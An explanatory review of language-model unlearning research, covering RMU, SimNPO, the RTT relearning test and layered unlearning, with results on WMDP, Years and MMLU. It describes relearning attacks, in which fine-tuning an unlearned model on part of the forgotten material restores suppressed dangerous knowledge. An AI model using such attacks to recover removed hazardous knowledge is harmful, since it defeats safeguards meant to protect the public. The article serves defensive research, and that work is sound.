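# Layered unlearning and how relearning some forgotten data restores the rest

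## Unlearning, and how a few relearned facts bring back the others

Unlearning is further training meant to make a language model lose chosen knowledge while keeping its other abilities. A model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, when a developer adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a vast body of text well. Some of that text contains information the developer later wants to remove from the model. The idea of unlearning started with privacy law, because European rules let people demand the deletion of their personal data, and a model trained on the data can still reproduce it. Copyrighted books raise a similar problem. In AI safety, the target is dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more virulent or attack a power grid's computers. Developers usually guard against misuse of this knowledge by training the model to refuse, but people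 keep finding prompts that get around refusals. If the knowledge were really gone, an attacker would gain nothing by getting around them.

Fine-tuning an unlearned model (training it a little more) on part of the forgotten material tends to restore much of the rest, including facts absent from the fine-tuning data. To reduce this effect, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) proposed a method in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* that makes the model unlearn the material in overlapping stages, so that relearning one part restores less of the others.

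### Forgetting without starting over

The surest way to make a model forget something is to retrain it from scratch on data that excludes that information. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the gold standard, but it requires the full training set and most of the original computation. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, calls it computationally infeasible for modern language models. Practical methods therefore alter the finished model with a comparatively short run of extra training.

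That run needs two collections of data. The forget set covers the knowledge to be removed, and the retain set covers data on which performance should stay the same. Without a retain set, the easiest way to remove a model's knowledge of virology would be to destroy its ability to write English. The standard test for dangerous knowledge is WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security (3,668 in the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark*). Unlearning aims for a low score on it. Recent work still follows the benchmark's recipe. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses papers and documents on the dangerous subjects as its forget set and Wikipedia text as its retain set.

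Choosing the retain set involves a compromise. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prepared retain sets of subject-specific biology and computing text but used Wikipedia instead, because their first unlearning method worked better when the retain and forget sets had little in common. Text too similar to the forget set risked teaching the unwanted material again. With Wikipedia, however, accuracy on ordinary virology and computer security fell along with the dangerous knowledge.

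### Three methods

Training works by lowering a number, the loss. Fan and colleagues write the general unlearning problem as a sum of two:

total loss = average forget loss + λ × average retain loss

Here λ sets the weight of the retain set. The retain loss is usually the standard language-model loss, −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to text y after prompt x. Lowering this loss keeps the retain text likely. Methods differ mostly in their forget loss.

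Gradient difference reverses the sign of the usual training loss on the forget text. Its forget loss is log p(y|x), so training makes that text less likely. This loss has no lower bound and keeps falling as the probability approaches zero, so training continues to change the model long after the answer has disappeared from the output, which damages its other abilities. On TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors, Fan and colleagues found that this forget loss with no retain term (plain gradient ascent) reduced a score for general usefulness from 0.62 to zero. Adding the retain term kept the score at 0.56.

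SimNPO puts in the missing floor. It borrows from preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another, and treats the forget text as the disfavoured answer:

forget loss = −(2/β) × log σ( −(β/|y|) × log p(y|x) )

In this formula |y| is the length of the text, β is a constant the developer picks, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. While the forget text is still likely, the loss drives its probability down much as gradient ascent would. Once the text is very unlikely, σ is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, and the loss barely changes the model any further. An older method, NPO, also tapers off this way, but it measures each probability against the original model's. Fan and colleagues dropped that comparison because it wasted effort on text the model had barely memorised.

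RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, leaves the output probabilities alone. It works on activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* gives its two terms:

forget loss = ‖a′ − c·u‖², retain loss = ‖a′ − a‖²

Here a and a′ are the activations at a chosen layer of the original model and the model being trained. The vector u points in a random direction fixed before training, and c is a large constant. On forget text, training pushes the activations toward the same meaningless vector, which leaves the later layers with little usable information. On retain text, the activations stay near their original values. Qian and colleagues sort the leading methods into two families: those that act on internal representations, represented by RMU, and those derived from gradient ascent, represented by SimNPO.

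### Removing knowledge or hiding it

All these losses measure either the model's output or the activations in one of its layers. A model can therefore score well on them whether the fact is gone from its weights or is still there but blocked from reaching the output.

An exact criterion for telling these apart comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, which is 1948. Suppose it had been 1949, and every text in the training data had said so. Pretraining would then have produced somewhat different weights. If unlearning has removed the fact, that difference should vanish: apart from the ordinary randomness of training, nobody holding the unlearned weights could tell which of the two histories they came from. With Y for the answer, θ for the weights before unlearning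 and U for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The definition only makes sense for answers that nobody could work out from other knowledge. A rough sense of history rules out a founding date a million years ago, but it does not separate 1948 from 1949.

Nobody can repeat pretraining without each fact in turn, so Deeb and Roger proposed a test called Retraining on T, or RTT. They take a set of facts that don't reveal one another, split it at random into two parts, T and V, and have the model unlearn both. They then fine-tune the model on T and test it on V. If unlearning removed the facts, the model can't get V from its weights or from T, so it should do little better than guessing. If unlearning only hid the facts, undoing the hiding for T may undo it for V too.

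High accuracy on V shows that the information was still in the weights after unlearning, provided T does not reveal it. If accuracy is low, a different attack might still recover the information. Deeb and Roger therefore define a good unlearning method as one that resists the best attack anyone can mount from T, and RTT is one candidate for that attack.

### What came back

Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and four datasets.

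| Dataset | Example of a fact | Where the model learned it | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| MMLU | The moving-coil circuit of a dynamometer wattmeter should have high resistance | Pretraining | Other MMLU subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | Linux's "seccomp" mode restricts the system calls a process can make | Pretraining | Educational web text |
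| Random Birthdays | Aidan Li was born in 1965 | Fine-tuning just before the test | MMLU subjects |

Deeb and Roger grouped the subjects in MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark, into ten broad categories with little overlap, so that T and V came from different fields. WMDP needed more work because many of its questions repeat one another or test a skill with a common template. They used keywords to remove the templated questions and a measure of textual similarity to remove near-duplicates, then checked the most similar remaining pairs by hand. This left 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity. Each dataset had five parts of 157 facts, four for T (628 facts) and one for V.

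They tested gradient difference, RMU and fine-tuning the model on sentences that state each of the wrong answers. They used plain sentences for unlearning but four-way multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so a method had to make the model lose the fact rather than just one wording of it. They tuned each method's strength so that accuracy on the retain set dropped by at most 5% of its original value. For RTT, they tried a range of learning rates, ran six passes over T, kept the best accuracy on V, and averaged over two choices of V. They estimated the sampling uncertainty at no more than about 5.5 percentage points.

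Their summary figure is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after RTT

The original model gets the same fine-tuning on T, so any general benefit from practising multiple-choice questions affects both accuracies in the ratio. For the three datasets of pretraining knowledge, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. RMU and gradient difference had lowered accuracy substantially, and fine-tuning on a few hundred unrelated facts restored most of it.

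The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returns, because it doesn't correct for guessing. With four choices, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which restores about four fifths of the original margin above chance.

To test whether the limit on retain accuracy had made the unlearning methods less effective, Deeb and Roger applied RMU more aggressively on the Years dataset, until retain accuracy fell to 25%. The model was then of little use for anything, but its accuracy on the forgotten years was still high after RTT. They also ran RTT on an unlearned model that RMU's developers had released, and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

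The results for Random Birthdays were different. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but it was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Because guessing alone gets some answers right, this is close to no recovery. These results correct an early version of the paper, in which RTT had recovered the birthdays as well. The dataset used in that version contained a few duplicate names with conflicting dates. Deeb and Roger found the error after a conference reviewer asked about duplicates, and most of the recovery for those two methods disappeared with a clean dataset.

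It is unclear why birthdays are an exception. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so knowledge added that way is easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Another possible explanation is that the model stores each birthday separately, because random name and date pairs have nothing in common. The exact years of historical events weaken this explanation, since they are nearly as isolated and did come back. With only one fine-tuned dataset, Deeb and Roger's explanation remains a guess. Still, researchers who teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning and then unlearn them, as users of TOFU do, may overestimate how well their method works.

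### An earlier sign

Some months earlier, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that forgotten keywords could return after relearning on text that omitted them. They used gradient ascent to make a model forget TOFU's fictional authors, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers from the same forget set, leaving out every item that named a particular book. When asked for one author's famous works, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After relearning, it gave the correct title, "Le Petit Sultan", which did not appear in the relearning text. In a second experiment, they unlearned the Harry Potter books and relearned from passages without the words "Hermione" or "Granger", and the model produced her full name again. After light unlearning, more than 70% of attempts recovered the keyword, but heavier unlearning made recovery harder.

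A smaller experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests why related text helps. They trained a model on lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred as a pair, unlearned the lists, and then fine-tuned the model on lists cut off at "Anthony". When the pair appeared seven times in the data, the longest relearning run recovered "Mark" in every test. The recovery rate was 23% with three repetitions and zero with one. Recovery in this experiment depended on a learned association between the text the attacker supplied and the text that returned. Deeb and Roger chose facts with as little such association as possible and still found strong recovery, so association between facts cannot fully explain it.

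### Does relearning reveal the facts or teach them?

Correct answers after fine-tuning may not show that a model already had the knowledge, because fine-tuning also teaches. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) give evidence for this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so its original training could not have included TOFU's invented authors. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors and tested it on held-out questions about others. Accuracy rose significantly, so something in the questions improves a model's answers even about people who were not in its training data. A test that retrains a model on part of TOFU and counts correct answers on the rest would mistake that gain for recovered knowledge.

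Feng and colleagues also criticize how answers are scored. One way to score a multiple-choice question is to check which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability. Another is to compare the probabilities of the answers' wording, averaged over their length. On WMDP's biology questions, fine-tuned models largely regained the original accuracy when scored by letter, but the recovery was often missing when they were scored by wording, especially in models unlearned with NPO. Feng and colleagues want evaluators to inject as little information as possible and to test models in the forms in which people will use them.

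A small project on unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B found similar evidence. Its author restored multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP biology by deleting a direction from the activations, which involves no relearning, and then read the models' explanations. Where an answer had changed, the reasoning supported the correct choice in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for a variant of it. Part of this is general damage from unlearning, since the reasoning was sound only about 60% of the time even on questions the models had answered correctly throughout. A smaller check after fine-tuning on unrelated mathematics problems found a similar pattern.

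Deeb and Roger's design answers the teaching objection better than the scoring one. They picked facts that do not reveal each other, and for Random Birthdays they ran the control needed in light of Feng and colleagues' result. They took a model that had never seen the birthdays and fine-tuned it on T, and it scored at most 31.2% on V, not far above guessing. RMU's result on that dataset is therefore the cleanest evidence in the paper, because the model recovered birthdays in V that retraining could not have taught it. Accuracy did not recover for two other methods, which shows that RTT does not produce correct answers on its own.

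No such control exists for the other three datasets, because any capable model has been trained on text about Juan Carlos. The case for them depends on filtering and inspection, and TOFU shows that questions about separate people can share regularities that nobody noticed. But the original model got the same fine-tuning, so it could have exploited those regularities too, and a hidden regularity would have to be very strong to explain recovery rates of at least 88% on three unrelated subjects.

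Deeb and Roger offer little on scoring because all their tests are multiple-choice. How much this matters depends on the question. If T holds no clue to V, even a correct letter must draw on information in the weights, so the zero-information criterion fails whether or not the model can explain its answer. If the question is whether an attacker gets back a usable source of knowledge, letters are weak evidence. Hu and colleagues' keywords are stronger evidence, because the model wrote them without seeing a list of choices. But Hu and colleagues also report that models unlearned with RMU soon answered multiple-choice questions again, while attempts to restore sentence completions failed.

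The opposite error is to mistake hidden knowledge for removed knowledge. RTT recovered facts in one stress test built to hide them individually, but Deeb and Roger concede that a method that hid each fact in a separate part of the model might defeat it, because fine-tuning on T would then leave whatever hides V in place. Layered unlearning is designed to do something like this, with separate suppression for separate parts of the forget set.

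## The layered algorithm and its tests in two small models

Layered unlearning is based on a guess about why relearning some forgotten facts restores others. Qian and colleagues suppose that ordinary unlearning leaves the knowledge in place and adds a learned mechanism, an inhibitor, that suppresses it whenever the forgotten subject comes up. A single training run over the whole forget set doesn't require more than one inhibitor, so one may suppress every fact. Fine-tuning on some of the facts would then remove the inhibitor for all of them, which would explain why Deeb and Roger's unrelated facts came back.

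*Erase or Hide?* (2025) provides separate evidence for the first half of this guess. It measured how much individual neurons contribute to a forgotten answer. Unlearning tended to create neurons that lower the answer's probability, while the neurons that had supported it stayed largely intact. The new neurons suppress the answer, but this result doesn't show whether different facts share a suppressor.

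If they do share one, the obvious remedy is to have several. Qian and colleagues borrow the idea from the "Swiss cheese" model of accident prevention, in which each barrier has holes, but in different places.

### The algorithm

Layered unlearning (LU) is a way of applying an existing unlearning method, such as RMU or SimNPO, several times. Write U(θ, F, R, γ) for the weights that the method produces from starting weights θ, forget set F, retain set R and settings γ, such as the learning rate. The developer splits the forget set into k separate folds, F₁ to F_k, and fixes their order. The procedure is then:

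1. Begin with an empty forget set, and put all k folds into the retain set alongside the ordinary retain data.
2. Move the next fold from the retain set to the forget set.
3. Run the unlearning method on the current weights with these two sets and the settings for this stage.
4. Go back to step 2 until every fold is in the forget set.

In symbols, stage i computes

θᵢ = U(θᵢ₋₁, F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fᵢ, R ∪ Fᵢ₊₁ ∪ … ∪ F_k, γᵢ)

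where ∪ means pooling the data. The odd part is the retain set. In every stage but the last, the developer trains the model to keep knowledge that it is supposed to lose in the end.

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues had already used unlearning in stages, before layered unlearning, in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024). They split an image classifier's forget set into three parts by how strongly the classifier had memorised each example, then unlearned the parts in turn, from least to most memorised. They wanted better forgetting and did not study whether the order affects relearning.

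Qian and colleagues illustrate LU with a list of social security numbers in three folds, A, B and C. In stage 1 the model must forget the numbers in A but still produce those in B and C. The retain loss penalises any damage to B and C, so the model can't use an inhibitor for the whole list and needs a narrower one, I_A, that acts only on A. In stage 2 the model must forget A and B but keep C, so the second inhibitor, I_AB, can act on both A and B but must leave C intact. In stage 3 the model must forget all three folds, and only the ordinary retain data limits what the third inhibitor, I_ABC, can suppress.

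To get predictions from this, assume that relearning a fold removes every inhibitor that covers it.

| Fold relearned | Inhibitors removed | Inhibitors left | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | I_A, I_AB, I_ABC | None | B and C return |
| B | I_AB, I_ABC | I_A | C returns, A stays forgotten |
| C | I_ABC | I_A, I_AB | A and B stay forgotten |

The same reasoning works for any number of folds. Relearning fold j removes the inhibitors from stage j onward, so the folds after j return and those before it stay suppressed. If an attacker has several folds, how much comes back depends on the earliest one. A developer who trusted this prediction would therefore use the last fold for the material outsiders can find most easily, and the first fold for the material they are least likely to have.

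### Why the order matters

The asymmetry comes from what each stage penalises. Stage 1 penalises suppressing B. By stage 2 the model has already lost A, so suppressing A again adds no penalty, and the new inhibitor can cover both A and B. But stage 2 could instead produce an inhibitor for B alone, I_B. Relearning A would then leave I_B in place, and the protection would work in both directions.

Qian and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the unlearning method. This makes the hypothesis too easy to fit to results, since it allows both one-way and two-way protection and doesn't predict which will occur. It does rule out the reverse pattern, in which relearning B restores A but relearning A leaves B forgotten.

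The order in which a model learned its data also affects ordinary unlearning. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned language models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets in four orders, then ran identical unlearning on one dataset, a set of safety refusals. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 when the model had learned them first and by 2.9 when it had learned them last.

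Yu and colleagues also proved a version of this for linear regression with more weights than data points. If two models have seen the same data in opposite orders, and their weights differ by Δ₀ at the start, then after t steps of gradient ascent the difference is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀

where I is the identity matrix and M depends only on the forget data and the step size. M stretches the part of the difference that the forget data can detect, so the two models' predictions move apart exponentially. The result covers methods that use no retain data, and it concerns the order of learning, not of forgetting. It makes an order effect in LU unsurprising without predicting which fold should end up protected.

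### Clusters on a plane

The first test of LU classifies points on a square, 120 units on a side. Points of class 1 form small round clusters, and points of class 0 are scattered evenly as a background. The classifier adds up 144 smooth bumps centred on a 12-by-12 grid, each multiplied by its own weight, and then adds one constant, so it has 145 adjustable numbers. It puts a point in class 1 if the sum is high there.

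Qian and colleagues divided the clusters at random into A, B and a retain group, each with five clusters. Forgetting a cluster means training the classifier to label its points as background, and relearning means restoring the original labels. The original classifier labelled every point in A and B correctly. The figures below are averages over ten random seeds.

| Relearned | Accuracy measured on | Ordinary unlearning | Layered unlearning |
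|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Nothing | B | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | A | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| A | B | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Before relearning, these accuracies were too similar to distinguish the two methods. Relearning B restored almost all of A after ordinary unlearning, but less than a third of it after LU. LU did not protect B when A was relearned, as the hypothesis predicts if stage 2 produced a shared inhibitor.

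After ordinary unlearning, relearning B also lowered accuracy on the retain task, from 0.96 to 0.80. With LU, retain accuracy after relearning B was 0.86. The retain task includes labelling the background correctly, so relearning B probably made the classifier label some of the background as class 1 too. Relearning in this classifier seems to spread to nearby points.

To make the effect easier to see, Qian and colleagues arranged the groups in rings, with A at the centre, B around it and the retain clusters outside, and drew the 144 weights as a heat map. After ordinary unlearning, relearning B also raised the classifier's output at the centre, which restored A. LU's first stage lowered the four central weights to forget A and raised the ring around them to keep B. The second stage suppressed B as well but preserved the difference between centre and ring. After that, relearning B left the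 centre low.

An inhibitor here is a patch of lowered weights, and the one-way result may arise simply because LU lowers the output for A further than the output for B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier assigns a point to class 1 when its output is above zero, and that LU leaves B at −5 and A at −15. Raising both by 10 restores B but leaves A at −5. Restoring A requires raising both by more than 15, which also restores B. Ordinary unlearning would leave both at about −5, so any rise that restores one restores the other.

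This account also fits the results when Qian and colleagues varied the overlap between folds. Relearning spread further when they used more clusters or assigned clusters to folds at random, since neighbouring clusters were then more likely to belong to different folds. When they gave each fold its own region of the plane, relearning spread much less, even after ordinary unlearning. LU resisted relearning in every arrangement, though less well with random assignment. Zhao and colleagues found a related effect in image classifiers, where forgetting became harder the more the forget and retain sets overlapped in the model's internal representation. A developer therefore gets some protection just by choosing folds that have little in common, if the forget set allows it.

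### A language with three tokens

The second test uses a very small language model with three tokens, a, b and r, in sequences of eight. After a or b, the next token is r 90% of the time. After r, it is another r 5% of the time, and otherwise a or b with equal probability. Knowledge A is what follows a, and knowledge B is what follows b. To make the model forget either one, Qian and colleagues trained it to give each of the three tokens a probability of one third after the corresponding token, while preserving its predictions after r.

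The model is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It has 4,288 weights and a single layer that contains only attention. Attention lets a position in a text draw information from earlier positions.

Accuracy on A was 0.91 originally and about 0.33 after either kind of unlearning. Relearning B raised it to 0.76 after ordinary unlearning and to 0.51 after LU. Similarly, relearning A raised accuracy on B to 0.78 after ordinary unlearning and to 0.53 after LU. LU therefore protected both folds this time, which suggests that stage 2 produced a separate inhibitor for B.

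Layering protected A only partially. Unlearning had lowered the layered model's accuracy on A by 0.57, and relearning B restored 0.17 of that, or about 30%. After ordinary unlearning, relearning B restored about 74% of the loss. If the inhibitors were fully separate, it should have restored none. About 30% of A also returned in the layered classifier on the plane. Either the inhibitors overlap more than the prediction table allows, or relearning one fold weakens the suppression of others without fully removing it.

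Predictions after r barely changed during relearning. Qian and colleagues take this as a sign that the inhibition is specific to a and b, since a model that had become less sure of everything would also have predicted worse after r.

### Swapping parts between models

Because the transformer is small, Qian and colleagues could look for the weights that provide the protection. They replaced some of the weights in an ordinarily unlearned model with those of the layered model, then ran relearning. The division of weights follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), in which the query-key weights determine which earlier token a position attends to, and the output-value weights determine how attending to it affects the prediction. The embedding weights turn tokens into internal numbers and back.

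| Parts taken from the layered model | Accuracy on A after relearning B | Accuracy on B after relearning A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Embedding | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Output-value | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Query-key | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Query-key and output-value | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The query-key weights alone provide roughly half of the protection. The output-value weights add little by themselves, but the two together come within 0.02 of the full layered model. The embedding weights don't help, and in one direction they make relearning slightly worse. None of the swaps changed accuracy much before relearning. It stayed between 0.30 and 0.39, so the better figures aren't the result of a swap breaking the model.

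Relearning also seems to depend on attention to spread. When Qian and colleagues removed the attention layer, relearning one token's statistics restored little or nothing of the other's. Elhage and colleagues explain that a transformer without layers predicts the next token from the current one alone. That is enough for this small language, so the task doesn't require the attention layer. But the model applies the same attention weights to a and b, which makes them a natural place for suppression that covers both. How the layered version of these weights resists relearning is still unexplained.

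### How far small models can be trusted

The two experiments show that the order of forgetting can change what relearning restores, even when the final forget set and the accuracy after unlearning are the same. Because both experiments used only two folds, they could not test the most distinctive prediction, that relearning the middle fold restores the last but not the first.

They are also weak evidence about mechanisms in large models. Training changes only the weights on the classifier's bumps, not the bumps themselves, so unlearning could not have erased anything from the underlying features. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) show how much this can matter. They trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained the networks to stop outputting one feature. They measured the probability that an input with the feature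 gets a higher output than an input without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

With the squeezing half of the network frozen, suppression lowered this figure to 0.505, and restoring a single number, the constant added to that output, raised it to 0.815. This is a very clear case of a removable inhibitor. But when Samanta and colleagues let the squeezing half train at the same rate as the rest, restoring the constant left the figure at 0.501. Simple predictors could then barely detect the feature inside the network, although more flexible ones still found traces. The same training objective therefore produced either a removable inhibitor or something closer to erasure, depending on which weights were free to change.

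The three-token transformer is the better model of real unlearning in one respect, because all its weights could change. It still lacks the other main component of a language model, the layers of neurons that alternate with attention. Elhage and colleagues, who also left out these layers, call the omission a "very dramatic simplification".

### What layering costs

LU needs k unlearning runs, compared with one for the ordinary method. Qian and colleagues argue that the extra computation is useful because LU reaches solutions that ordinary unlearning would not reach no matter how long it ran.

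Tuning may be the heavier burden. Each stage has to suppress the new fold without damaging the folds still in the retain set, and the right balance changes from stage to stage. For the three-fold version of RMU on WMDP, Qian and colleagues gave fold A a forget weight of 0.39 in the first stage. In the second stage, the weights were 0.05 for A and 0.50 for B. In the third, they were zero to two decimal places for A, 0.03 for B, and 0.33 for C. The algorithm formally keeps all earlier folds in the forget set at every stage, but here the last stage hardly trained on A, so any further suppression of A had to be a side effect of training on B and C.

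More folds make the balancing harder, because the model has to distinguish each pair of folds, and k folds form k(k−1)/2 pairs. Three folds make 3 pairs, four make 6, and ten make 45. The number of cases to test grows even faster. An attacker might hold any combination of some but not all of the folds, which gives 2ᵏ − 2 cases. That is 6 cases for three folds, 14 for four, and 1,022 for ten. Qian and colleagues used at most four folds.

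## Tests on a language model

Qian and colleagues also tested layering with three and four folds on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model with about 7 billion weights. They ran separate experiments on the dangerous subjects in WMDP, the years of twentieth-century events, and part of MMLU. For MMLU, the model had to forget fields such as geography, chemistry and business and keep others such as law, history and health.

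Each dataset has 735 four-choice questions, which the researchers divided at random into folds. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25. They counted a fold as forgotten once accuracy on it fell to about 0.35, because a model that guesses would rarely score higher, even on the smallest folds.

In the relearning tests, the attacker has one or more complete folds and tries to recover the others. Qian and colleagues tested every such combination of folds with two attacks. Question relearning fine-tunes the model on multiple-choice questions, and text relearning fine-tunes it on plain text about the same subject. The researchers ran eight passes over the questions or five over the text, measured accuracy on the missing folds after each pass, and kept the highest figure, which assumes the attacker knows when to stop.

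### Relearning the middle fold

These are the accuracies on WMDP with three folds, before and after question relearning. L-RMU and L-SimNPO are the layered versions of RMU and SimNPO.

| Relearned | Tested | Prediction with layering | RMU | L-RMU | SimNPO | L-SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | Forgotten | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Nothing | B | Forgotten | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
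| Nothing | C | Forgotten | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| A | B | Returns | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| A | C | Returns | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| B | A | Stays forgotten | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| B | C | Returns | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| C | A | Stays forgotten | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| C | B | Stays forgotten | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The final accuracies for L-RMU mostly fit the prediction. After relearning C, accuracy on A was 0.26, about the level of guessing, compared with 0.43 for the ordinary RMU model. Relearning B brought accuracy on C back to 0.50 but on A only to 0.31. The worst fit is accuracy on B after relearning C, which was 0.34 for L-RMU, only slightly lower than the 0.39 for RMU.

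Layering did not protect the last fold and may have made it easier to recover. After relearning A, accuracy on C was 0.45 with RMU and 0.50 with L-RMU. Each fold has only 245 questions, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about ±0.06, and the gap could be due to chance. But accuracy on C was also higher with L-RMU after relearning B, and in the four-fold experiment, text relearning on A brought accuracy on the last fold to 0.57 with L-RMU and 0.47 with RMU.

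L-SimNPO protected the folds more evenly. All six of its accuracies after relearning were 0.03 to 0.14 lower than SimNPO's, and C benefited too. This is consistent with the inhibitor hypothesis if each stage produces a separate inhibitor, but the training weights may also explain it. L-RMU's last stage hardly trained on A and B, while L-SimNPO's last stage gave all three folds the same forget weight. L-SimNPO's last stage was therefore close to ordinary unlearning on the whole forget set, starting from a model that had already forgotten two thirds of it. Some of the extra resistance may come from unlearning the same material repeatedly, whatever the order.

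Text relearning on L-SimNPO is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Relearning B raised accuracy on A from 0.29 to 0.45, but relearning A raised accuracy on B only from 0.32 to 0.35. This is close to the pattern the hypothesis rules out, in which relearning the second fold restores the first but relearning the first does not restore the second. Similarly, A reached 0.47 after relearning on C, while C reached 0.40 after relearning on A. The evidence is weak because the folds are small, but it suggests that L-SimNPO resists relearning for a different reason than L-RMU does.

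### Scores below chance

How well L-RMU protected fold A on WMDP depends on what its starting accuracy of 0.15 means. Qian and colleagues compare two methods by the accuracy that relearning regains. They call this a recovery rate, like Deeb and Roger's measure, but it is a different quantity, and relative recovery is a clearer name:

relative recovery = (layered accuracy after relearning − before) ÷ (unlayered accuracy after relearning − before)

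A value of 0 means that relearning gained nothing on the layered model, and 1 means that layering made no difference. Above 1, layering made recovery worse. The formula has one extra rule, which is that any "before" accuracy under 0.25 counts as 0.25. For A after question relearning on C, this gives

(0.26 − 0.25) ÷ (0.43 − 0.27) ≈ 0.06

Without the floor at 0.25, the result is very different:

(0.26 − 0.15) ÷ (0.43 − 0.27) ≈ 0.69

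Layering blocked nearly all of the recovery by the first calculation, but less than a third by the second. The test of the middle fold has the same problem. Relearning B raised A by 0.16 and C by 0.17, although A should have stayed forgotten and C should have returned.

A model can score below chance because it still recognises the correct answer and avoids it. In that case the knowledge is intact, and the floor hides a real change when accuracy rises back to 0.26. Alternatively, the damaged model may prefer certain letters whatever the question, and those letters may happen to be wrong unusually often in fold A. Then a score of 0.15 is equivalent to guessing, and the floor is appropriate. The second explanation seems more likely for RMU, because its loss scrambles activations without reference to the answer options and so does not reward avoiding the correct one. Shuffling the options would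 help to distinguish the two explanations, because a preference for letters would average out to about 0.25, while avoidance would keep the score low.

Another solution is to compare methods only when they have forgotten the same amount. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) does this for a different defence. It saves the model after every unlearning pass, attacks each saved copy, and compares copies that had nearly the same accuracy before the attack.

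### Years and MMLU

On Years, the floor doesn't affect the result for A, because L-RMU left accuracy on that fold at 0.29. It was still 0.29 after question relearning on C, while the RMU model's accuracy on A rose from 0.30 to 0.54. This is the strongest evidence for layering, since the date of one event is also unlikely to reveal the date of another. The middle fold, B, was less well protected. Relearning C brought accuracy on B to 0.43 with L-RMU and 0.58 with RMU. Layering also gave some protection in the other direction, as accuracy on B after relearning A was 0.47 with L-RMU and 0.55 with RMU.

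On MMLU, question relearning on C brought accuracy on A to 0.33 with L-RMU and 0.53 with RMU. Relearning B brought it to 0.30 and 0.52, respectively. The last fold again recovered more with L-RMU, reaching 0.59 after relearning B, compared with 0.51 for RMU.

Layering did little harm to general ability as Qian and colleagues measured it, by accuracy on MMLU. Accuracy on the whole exam was 0.58 before unlearning. In the three-fold WMDP experiment, it fell to 0.57 with RMU, L-RMU and SimNPO, and to 0.55 with L-SimNPO. After unlearning Years, it was still 0.58 with both RMU and L-RMU. When the forget set came from MMLU itself, accuracy on the remaining fields fell from 0.59 to 0.55 with RMU and 0.54 with L-RMU. A broad exam could still miss damage to subjects close to the forget set, such as the ordinary virology where Li and colleagues had seen losses.

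Giving each fold its own random vector in RMU might by itself keep the suppression of different folds separate. As a control, Qian and colleagues trained RMU-Split, which uses a separate vector for each fold but unlearns all folds in one run, and a layered version of it. On WMDP, after question relearning on C, accuracy on A was 0.40 with RMU-Split and 0.25 with the layered version, so separate vectors do not explain the protection.

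The ordinary RMU model in the WMDP tests is the one Li and colleagues released, so it may differ from L-RMU in more than the layering. Qian and colleagues trained both versions of RMU-Split themselves, which makes that pair the fairer comparison.

### Why text restores more

Text relearning was the stronger attack on RMU and L-RMU for WMDP and MMLU, as accuracy on A after relearning C illustrates.

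| Dataset | RMU, questions | RMU, text | L-RMU, questions | L-RMU, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| MMLU | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Years | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Part of the reason may be that a model can soon answer every practice question correctly and then have little left to learn from them. Training on text requires it to predict whole passages, which involves much more of the forgotten subject.

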